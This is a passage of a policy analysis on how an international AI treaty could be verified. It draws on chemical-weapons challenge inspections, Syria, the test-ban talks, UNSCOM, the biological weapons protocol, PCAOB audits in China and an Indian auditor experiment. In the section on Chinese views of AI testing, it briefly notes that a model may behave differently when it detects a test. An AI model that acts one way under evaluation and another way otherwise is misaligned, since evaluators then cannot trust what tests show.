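The accuser draws the first perimeter, at least 10 meters outside any building. The host may propose a larger one but not a smaller one, and should keep it close to the original. If talks at the site bring no agreement within 72 hours, the host's version becomes final. This delays the inspectors but doesn't reduce the area they can inspect, because the host must still give access within the area the accuser requested. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension.

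The host can have five days (12 + 108 hours) between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Inspectors watch the exits for part of that time and can search departing trucks, within limits, but not people or private cars. The delay is tolerable for chemical weapons because traces are hard to remove. In 2025 and 2026, OPCW teams in Syria still found chemical warfare agents in samples from decaying barrels in the ground.

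An AI data center would be a mixed case. Nobody could remove 10,000 chips through a guarded gate unnoticed, so inspectors who arrived late could still get a useful count. But an operator could halt a forbidden training run in minutes, and an employee could carry the finished model out on a portable drive or send it over a network. Challenge inspectors would therefore need activity logs that the operator could not alter before the inspectors arrived.

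### Managed access

Even after the team enters, managed access lets the host protect things unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room. It may also ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

Inspectors who choose buildings at random can easily miss evidence. If they can enter 5 of 20 similar buildings and one holds the evidence, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. The chance rises to 60 percent if three buildings hold evidence. Hiding something is risky because the host cannot predict which buildings the inspectors will pick, but a clean result is weak proof of innocence.

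For that reason, the convention requires a host that withholds full access to make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion by other means. If it covers a machine, for example, it could lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway. The host must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use national security or its constitution to conceal a violation. Whether an effort was reasonable is a judgment, so the inspectors' report to the council would have to describe what they saw and how the host had cooperated.

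Chemical analysis allows more exact protection because the host can insist that the test show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. OPCW inspectors can run their analyzer in a mode that compares a sample with a reference library and displays only matches, so even an inspector who wanted to steal the company's recipe would not see it. This is a working example of what Daley calls filterability, though checking for listed chemicals is much simpler than determining what a cluster of AI chips has been computing.

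The filter can miss a weapon that is not in the library. Schedule 1 did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, although one of them had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018. An AI filter that recognized only familiar kinds of training could similarly miss a new method.

### Why no state has requested one

By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection or invoked the convention's formal procedure for investigating the use of chemical weapons. The OPCW trains for both, but nobody knows how either would work if the host country were hostile.

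The OPCW explains that states have preferred missions designed for each case, and lists operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. This explains well why the procedure for investigating chemical attacks has gone unused, but it explains the lack of challenge inspections less well, because most of these missions went to countries that had asked for help after someone used poison there. Britain, for example, invited the OPCW to Salisbury, but no state asked it to search a suspected laboratory in Russia.

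The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons program, yet it has not requested a search. The procedure may discourage states from making requests. The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source, and a search that came five days late and found nothing would help the accused state claim innocence. That state could also respond with a request of its own. These motives are plausible, but governments rarely explain why they decide not to make a request.

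The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, which hid weapons throughout 11 years of membership under Bashar al-Assad even though any other member could have demanded a search. Some defenders of the system argue that the threat deters violations without anyone using it, which may be true of some countries.

The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative, as its director-general told members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) and repeated in March 2026 about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. If an AI treaty gave its inspectorate a yearly quota of short-notice visits like New START's, inspectors could visit a suspicious site without waiting for one government to antagonize another by requesting an inspection.

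Many members have also neglected practical preparations for inspections. As of May 2025, 144 of the 193 had promised inspectors two-year visas or required none, and the rest offered shorter visas or had given no usable answer. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other entry point for inspection teams. These gaps could delay an emergency visit even to a state willing to accept it.

### The limits in American law

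The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 and passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998 to carry it out. The act gave American companies and officials three protections that weaken inspections.

- The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if it could threaten national security.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
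- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

Some of these limits conflict with the convention more than others. The convention requires a host to take account of its constitutional rules on searches, so it allows for warrants, although a judge could refuse one if the accuser's evidence is too weak. The rule on samples requires them to be analyzed inside the inspected country, which defeats much of the purpose of an independent test. The president's power to refuse an inspection conflicts with the convention most directly, because a host may protect secrets during a challenge inspection but may not turn the inspectors away.

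Critics, including the chemical weapons specialists Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker, warned that other governments would copy these exemptions. A country with something to hide could pass the same law and cite the American example. The United States would then have lost more than it gained, because it wanted other countries inspected far more than it needed protection from inspection itself. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, but other countries can cite the law even if it is never used.

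Supporters of the limits replied that the Senate would not have approved the convention without concessions. The convention needed 67 votes and received 74, over the opposition of Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate attached 28 conditions, including the rule on samples and the requirement for warrants. The margin of only seven votes makes the argument credible for those two conditions, but not for the president's power to refuse, which Congress added a year and a half after the Senate vote. At most, that power helped pass the law that opened American plants to inspection, and industry inspections there did not begin until 2000.

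The act also has a better provision, which allows a company to seek damages from the US government if the company loses trade secrets because of an international inspector's conduct. This gives the company a remedy that the OPCW doesn't offer, without keeping the inspector out. Negotiators of an AI treaty could ask every member to provide the same remedy and forbid unilateral exemptions in the treaty.

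### National laboratories under OPCW control

The OPCW delegates off-site sample testing to outside laboratories. It divides each sample and sends portions to at least two "designated laboratories" in different countries. Many are government laboratories, such as the Swiss civil defense laboratory at Spiez and the British defense laboratory at Porton Down. A laboratory must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay designated.

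The OPCW chooses the laboratories, controls the samples in transit and compares the results. The laboratories do not decide whether a state has violated the convention. The OPCW can also include control samples whose contents it already knows, which would expose a careless or dishonest laboratory. Rahman's contract for monitors uses the same method. When two laboratories work separately, a false result would usually require both to make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

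These precautions make the outside laboratory's nationality less important, but they do not prevent political attacks on the result. After the Salisbury poisoning, Russia's foreign minister disputed the finding by announcing that the Spiez laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western countries had once possessed. The OPCW answered that the substance was a BZ ingredient its own laboratory had put into a control sample as a quality check. Most governments accepted this explanation.

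An AI treaty could copy the arrangement for tasks such as rerunning a sample of training jobs or testing a chip for tampering. Two or more approved laboratories, private or public, could do the work, and the treaty body could mix known cases in with the real ones. The method works only if inspectors can divide the evidence and move it. Moving evidence could expose more in AI than in chemistry, because a copy of a model's code could be the secret itself, while a chemical sample reveals few of a factory's secrets.

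### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. It declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. An international operation removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list.

The list was false, and inspectors found gaps in it almost at once. A special team held 27 rounds of consultations with Assad's officials, and Syria amended its declaration 20 times. When Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW had settled only 7 of the 26 major questions it had raised. The inspectors were right to withhold their approval for a decade, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them controlled their access.

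Syria also kept using gas. An OPCW fact-finding mission examined 76 allegations and identified 20 likely or confirmed attacks: 14 with chlorine, 3 with sulfur mustard and 3 with sarin. Its mandate did not include determining who carried them out. A joint investigation with the United Nations blamed Syria for four attacks and the Islamic State for two, then ended in November 2017 when Russia blocked its renewal in the Security Council. The next year, the convention's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and Russia could not block this because no member has a veto.

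The OPCW concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. At a Security Council meeting in 2025, Russia's representative accused the OPCW of "direct forgery" over Douma, while other members praised its work, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Two former OPCW inspectors had also challenged an earlier report on the attack. In 2020, an inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found that the two had breached confidentiality and did not have all the evidence. Strict secrecy can protect companies and witnesses, but it also makes disputes among inspectors harder for outsiders to judge.

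OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any state. Access improved only when the government changed. The new authorities let inspectors in from March 2025 and handed over tens of thousands of pages of records. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 locations beyond the original 26 were involved in the program. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In July the OPCW's council restored Syria's vote as a reward for "constructive engagement", according to AP (2026), although the declaration was still incomplete. In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

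Syria's cooperation has not solved every problem. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the new authorities not to move them, but security concerns delayed the visit until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from gas cylinders, but not enough to establish what the cylinders had held.

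## What states object to when they refuse foreign inspectors

Governments that refuse foreign inspectors often cite sovereignty. The term covers at least five objections, which rest on different claims and need different remedies.

| Objection | Claims it rests on | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Inspectors would see military secrets, and a hostile government would learn them | Soviet Union, 1960–63; Iraq, 1991–2002 |
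| Trade secrets | Inspectors would see valuable commercial information, and hiding it would make the visit useless | United States, biological weapons protocol, 2001 |
| Domestic law | The constitution bars such searches, or bars foreigners from making them, and a treaty cannot change that | United States, since the 1950s |
| Unequal burden | The agreement subjects some states to inspection and spares others that do the same things | India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
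| Control of standards | A rival designed the tests and could tilt them toward its own companies | China and American AI evaluations |

A government can also use a sound objection as an excuse. Its stated reason is more believable if it admits inspectors once someone fixes the problem it named than if it admits them only when something else changes.

### The test ban talks and the fear of spies

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, after the United States had proposed 20 visits a year, the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said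 the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated the charge in April 1962, in reply to an appeal from Britain and the United States for international control of a test ban. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he complained that they had given him an ultimatum to let in spies or see the United States resume testing, and that people used this tone only with a defeated country. He may therefore have objected out of wounded pride as well as fear of exposure.

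In March 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Kennedy that Soviet objections to inspection seemed to cover even teams made up entirely of inspectors from neutral countries. The State Department's *Tosec 95 to Geneva, March 21* reproduces his message. The Soviet Union also opposed putting a worldwide detection system under a single administrator, and wanted a three-man body and a veto over inspections. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* quotes Khrushchev's complaint that the American plan would subject Soviet defense "to the will of a third party", which even a neutral administrator would have been.

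In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev agreed to two or three visits a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors traveled to a site. In return, the inspectors would need to be able to confirm that they had reached the right place and examine a limited area around it. Kennedy admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military base, and called this a real problem that the two sides could work out.

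By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, Macmillan thought that Khrushchev had weakened his own case by accepting three. Refusing every inspection as espionage had been logical, but it was hard to argue that three visits were safe and that four, five, six or seven were not. This argument isn't conclusive, because more visits would have exposed more places. But if Kennedy's precautions had worked, four more escorted trips could hardly have revealed much about so large a country.

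The difference mattered more for catching violations. Macmillan assumed about 25 unexplained tremors a year. He put the chance of catching a single secret test at nearly one in four with seven inspections, one in five with five, and one in nine with three. A series of tests would be easier to catch. If four of the 25 tremors were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, they would have a 76 percent chance of reaching at least one test with seven visits and a 42 percent chance with three.

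Some of the deadlock had nothing to do with spying. The American negotiator Arthur Dean held informal talks with Soviet officials without an interpreter. The officials came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he had agreed to a few only to get a deal. This suggests that his number was a political concession and not an estimate of how much exposure the Soviet Union could bear.

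The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the number of visits and leave the procedures for later. Washington and London doubted that they could agree on a number until they knew how the visits would work. In a joint letter of April 15 (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963), Kennedy and Macmillan raised the idea of a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in years with more suspicious events.

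On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments then settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no on-site inspections. An AI agreement could also avoid inspections by limiting only what satellites and chip sales records can reveal, but it would leave out most of what happens inside a data center.

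### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had better evidence that inspectors were spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no approved budget, so governments lent it inspectors, paid their salaries and supplied equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced it. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), UNSCOM's deputy chairman recalls being on loan from the US State Department. Iraq complained that UNSCOM cared more about collecting intelligence than about disarmament, and temporarily barred American inspectors.

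The complaint was at least partly true. By early 1999 the Clinton administration had confirmed installing equipment in Iraq to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. That March, The Washington Post reported a second operation. Its sources said American technicians who installed a video link for UNSCOM's cameras in 1996 had hidden antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and was unrelated to its mandate. According to Time, American officials defended any spying as help for the inspectors, but that defense could not apply to the hidden antennas.

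A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the recommendation was not a hostile verdict on UNSCOM. The Security Council followed the advice in December, when it set up the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). *UN Resolution 1284* made the commission's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.

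UNMOVIC's plan, published by the United Nations (2000), allowed unpaid experts on loan from governments only in special circumstances. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC but could not expect any in return. Its money came from Iraqi oil sales instead of donations, and it bought most of its own equipment. Buying equipment matters as much as employing staff directly, because the reported antennas were hidden in a machine that even an inspector with no loyalty to Washington could have carried into Iraq. An AI inspectorate would have to control its equipment as well as pay its own staff.

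These reforms had drawbacks. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months of its creation, and in the early years many governments lent it their best people. UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own inspectors. Its roster drew on more than 50 countries, but people who have produced biological weapons are scarce and come from very few states. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking their knowledge of Iraqi sites with them. Engineers who have trained the most capable AI models are also concentrated in a few countries, mainly the two that would most distrust each other's citizens.

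The Security Council fixed the problem Iraq had complained about by making UNMOVIC independent, but Iraq still refused at first to let it in. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the British government's official inquiry into the war, explains that Iraq did not accept the new resolution because it offered no certain end to sanctions. Iraq apparently hoped that the sanctions would erode with little effort. It admitted UNMOVIC's inspectors only under threat of war, in November 2002, as American forces gathered in the Gulf.

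Changing the inspectors' employer was still worthwhile. UNMOVIC found that Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of a hidden agenda when the inspectors came from so many countries. But UNSCOM's record shows that compromised inspectors can be effective. Iraq stopped its secret missile projects once UNSCOM's monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country.

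### Trade secrets and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. According to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks in July 2001 wanted to complete the protocol from the chairman's draft. On July 25 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

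USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) objects to inspections because a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the ordinary layout of its equipment could reveal why it was efficient. A company would have to conceal so many innocent things that it could look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2016) quotes a 1999 American bill stating that a single strain of bacterium is a large part of some companies' investment and that losing one to an inspector could cost billions of dollars.

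Mahley's other main argument was that the visits would achieve very little. Almost any sizable biology laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which opened, closed and moved. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of that selection. Most visits would have taken place in countries unlikely to have a weapons program. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.

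The second argument better explains the decision. A government might accept a substantial commercial risk to catch a weapons program, but it would not accept even a small one for a visit with no benefit. Mahley denied that drug industry lobbying drove the decision, according to USINFO (2001). The industry probably influenced it indirectly, though. Drug companies had pressed for strict limits on what inspectors could see, and those limits gave officials another reason to doubt that inspectors would find anything. Mahley also said that the draft endangered American research on defenses against biological weapons, which is a military secret rather than a commercial one.

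Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the protocol too, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report both claims in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, and cite an official in Geneva who said that no other country at the talks had opposed the protocol. However, several delegations had serious demands, especially over export controls, so the talks might have failed even without the American rejection.

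The best reply to the commercial argument came from the industry. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) brought together drug and biotechnology specialists who had worked on ways to inspect plants. Earlier groups in the same project had rejected the common view that effective monitoring must compromise trade secrets. Drug companies also let US Food and Drug Administration inspectors see their production methods in detail, because they cannot sell their products otherwise. American companies that export medicines often admit foreign regulators for the same reason.

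Choosing a different inspector could therefore reduce the fear of losing trade secrets. A company has less to fear from a regulator that already knows its methods, or from a monitor that would have to pay for a leak, than from an official whose home country has a competing firm. Changing the inspector would not, however, have made the biological visits more informative. AI inspections are easier in this respect, at least for now, because a very large training run is harder to hide than a microbe in an ordinary laboratory.

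### American constitutional limits

Mahley told the other delegations that parts of the draft would also prevent Senate approval. He granted that the exceptions the United States wanted could in theory let other states abuse the system, but he expected any abuse to be obvious to an objective observer. American lawyers have debated since the 1950s how far the Constitution requires such exceptions. They have argued separately about searches and about who may carry them out.

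The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot take that protection away. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, concluded in *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958) that the Constitution still left room for extensive inspections. But David Koplow's *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) warned that some treaty searches of private property could be unconstitutional.

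Supreme Court decisions leave governments a workable way to carry out routine inspections. Since 1967, safety inspectors have generally needed a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can grant one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the owner has broken the law. In a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, inspectors may not need a warrant. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so a treaty would probably have to rely on warrants or the company's consent. Challenge inspections are harder to authorize because they single out one site on suspicion, and the 1998 law on chemical inspections requires a criminal warrant for them.

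The Fourth Amendment would still apply to a private monitor, because American courts treat a private party that searches on the government's instructions as the government's agent. Real consent removes this obstacle. If a company accepts inspections in a contract, for example to win government work, the inspector may work for any employer and come from any country that the contract allows.

In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), John Yoo argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave international inspectors power they could not lawfully hold. The Constitution sets out how the United States must appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, and international inspectors have not been appointed that way. The best reply is that an inspector who measures and reports doesn't force anyone to do anything, because an American official obtains the warrant and secures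 entry before the inspector goes in.

That reply is convincing for inspectors who gather facts, but it would be much weaker for a foreign inspector who could order a company to stop a training run. Yoo's objection depends on who employs the inspector, so an AI treaty could meet it by reserving every compulsory step for American officials. The United States already does roughly this. Government escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors in Utah and still accompany chemical weapons inspectors, and no court has stopped either group.

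Calling an inspectorate private may not exempt it from these rules either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it as a private nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government when deciding how its members could be appointed and removed.

### India and the unequal treaty

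The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempts its five recognized nuclear powers from the inspections that other members must accept. Only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 qualify for the exemption. India called this discrimination and refused to join, and the treaty text does explicitly treat the two groups differently.

Defenders of the treaty answer that it also commits the five powers to pursue disarmament, and that everyone is safer with five nuclear states than with 25. The first argument is much weaker now, because the five still have their weapons more than half a century later. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson made a more practical concession by offering to let international inspectors into American nuclear facilities with no direct national security significance. The offer was partly meant to reassure allies such as West Germany, whose companies feared that inspections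 would burden them but not their American competitors. It could not satisfy India, because American weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors.

India had admitted inspectors since the early 1970s to reactors it had built with foreign help, under agreements that covered only those sites, so it did not object to the inspectors themselves. Its complaint about equality was true, but it also suited India's wish to keep the option of building weapons. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

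India accepted more inspection as part of a new bargain with the United States, negotiated from 2005. It divided its nuclear program into civilian and military parts and promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent international safeguards. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their ban on trade with India. India's inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the same agency that would have inspected it under the treaty. Critics complained that the deal rewarded India for staying outside the treaty.

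An AI agreement could provoke the same objection if it let the countries that lead today keep their most capable models and stopped everyone else from building equivalents. Adding inspectors from more countries would not correct that inequality. Applying the same limits to every country would help, as would opening American and Chinese data centers to the same inspections as everyone else's. Other states would probably also ask for something in return, such as access to the models they had agreed not to build.

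### Who writes the tests

Inspectors can count chips with little more than an agreed definition of a chip, but somebody has to write a test before they can judge whether a model is dangerous. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American institutions have written most of the standards, and have written them for American companies' products. Dong gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which only selected institutions could access when the company announced it in April 2026. Dong thinks the selection followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Seen from Beijing, tests built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests.

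American conduct gives this worry some support. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if the findings were accurate, a Chinese official would see an American agency testing Chinese products and an American politician using the results to promote American ones.

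Dong is open to China accepting outside checks. Dong concedes that Washington has good reason to doubt an unverified safety pledge, and rejects the common advice to build trust before cooperating, because Cold War inspections began without trust. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence a developer must supply. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Cryptographic records could prove which model had run and what it had done, without revealing its inner workings.

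Dong also recognizes that a single certificate would not be enough, because developers update their models quickly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Even then, governments would argue about where to set the limits and where the test data came from.

Replacing the inspector would do little about this objection, because a Swiss or Chinese inspector who applied an American test would get the result the test was built to give. Designing the test jointly would address the objection directly, though it could be slow, as the dispute over the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk showed. Dong is an academic and does not speak for the Chinese government, but the article shows that a Chinese critic of American evaluations can support intrusive verification.

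### How China came to admit American audit inspectors

China refused inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, for more than a decade before letting them in. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed a law in 2002 that required the PCAOB to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. This included firms in China, because many Chinese companies sell shares in New York. Beijing objected on the grounds of sovereignty and the danger that audit files would contain state secrets. A securities law in force from March 2020 also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly on Chinese territory.

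Beijing treated the PCAOB as a foreign regulator even though it is a private corporation. A certified private monitor that reported to an American agency, or to a treaty body with American members, could expect the same treatment.

In 2020, after a large fraud at the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, Congress set a penalty for refusing inspection by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk of delisting. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that on-site inspections should be conducted mainly by Chinese officials, and on August 26 the two sides signed an agreement.

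The agreement settled practical questions of access that the threat alone could not. The PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff could interview the auditors and see complete audit files, with special viewing procedures for certain sensitive data such as personal information. Chinese regulators said of the same arrangement that the Americans would receive documents through the Chinese side and conduct interviews with its participation, so each government could tell its own public that it had kept control.

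More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The board announced in December 2022 that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits that inspectors reviewed and in three of the four PwC audits. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because their staff had cheated on training tests.

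The access was still in place at the end of 2024, but it depends on China's continuing consent, and a new refusal lasting two years would bring back the trading ban. The agreement may also have been less successful than it looks. Two weeks before it, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB insisted that it could still inspect audits from the years when those companies were listed, but it would not be able to inspect their future files, which were probably among the most sensitive.

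Beijing agreed to admit inspectors with the same nationality and employer as those it had refused. It did so when its companies faced exclusion from American markets and negotiators had found procedures it could defend at home. An AI agreement would be harder to reach this way because both countries would have to admit inspectors. The United States could threaten to withhold chips or markets from China, but China would need comparable leverage to get its inspectors into American laboratories. AI developers' code is also far more valuable to a rival than most audit files.

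### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

Official statements on international control of AI are mostly about authority in general, so a government that objects to a world regulator might still accept inspectors under a narrow treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and he rejected global governance of AI again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This position fits President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation", and it would make American support for a permanent UN AI inspectorate very hard to win. It is weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a deal in which American and Chinese officials visit each other's data centers.

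In a September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, including an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He was proposing to use AI to check biology, not to inspect AI developers. Still, the United States ended the protocol talks in 2001, and its president now says that new technology could make the same convention verifiable.

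China speaks more favorably of international institutions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists seven official documents published between November 2022 and September 2025, including a Global AI Governance Initiative and a Global AI Governance Action Plan. China favors a central role for the United Nations and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Its action plan supports risk testing and the sharing of safety information. But an organization for cooperation would not necessarily have the right to enter laboratories.

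China broadened its language on sovereignty in 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) introduces a principle of "digital sovereignty". Under this principle, every country may choose its own path for developing AI and its own AI products, and nobody should force it to take sides. Its most obvious target is American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. A Chinese negotiator could also cite the principle against a ceiling on training runs, but the ministry's summary does not mention inspectors. China has accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention while holding equally firm views on sovereignty.

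China's position on nuclear verification is the most specific guide to its attitude toward inspection. In *Positions and views of the Government of China*, a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Beijing supports research on verifying nuclear disarmament but insists that verification measures belong to particular treaties. It opposes a standard template for future agreements, and it wants the experts who study the subject to work by consensus, starting with the easier tasks. If China took the same view of AI, it would resist creating an inspectorate before there was a treaty to enforce, and it would expect a say in every procedure. It might be more willing to discuss how inspectors could count chips at a few declared sites under an agreement that bound the United States equally.

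## Private inspectors in other fields: experiments, audit data and failures

A government that turns away foreign officials might accept a private firm, but the other parties would need reason to believe its reports. Private inspectors already check factories, ships, aircraft and company accounts in many countries. Researchers have measured how thoroughly some of them report, and official inquiries have explained several serious failures. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India that compared private auditors' reports with independent measurements.

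### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court created the system because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards that a treaty body might also choose. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the required measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

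Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
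- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

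Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules. This let the researchers judge both groups of auditors by the same standard.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. This was clearest for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Inventing a figure just under the limit cost less than taking a real measurement and was unlikely to attract attention.

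The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the terms of employment, not from better auditors.

The study's estimates also give a rough idea of how many violations a private auditor would report, which the deterrence formula left open. The last column is calculated from the other two.

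| | Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Share of violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| New rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

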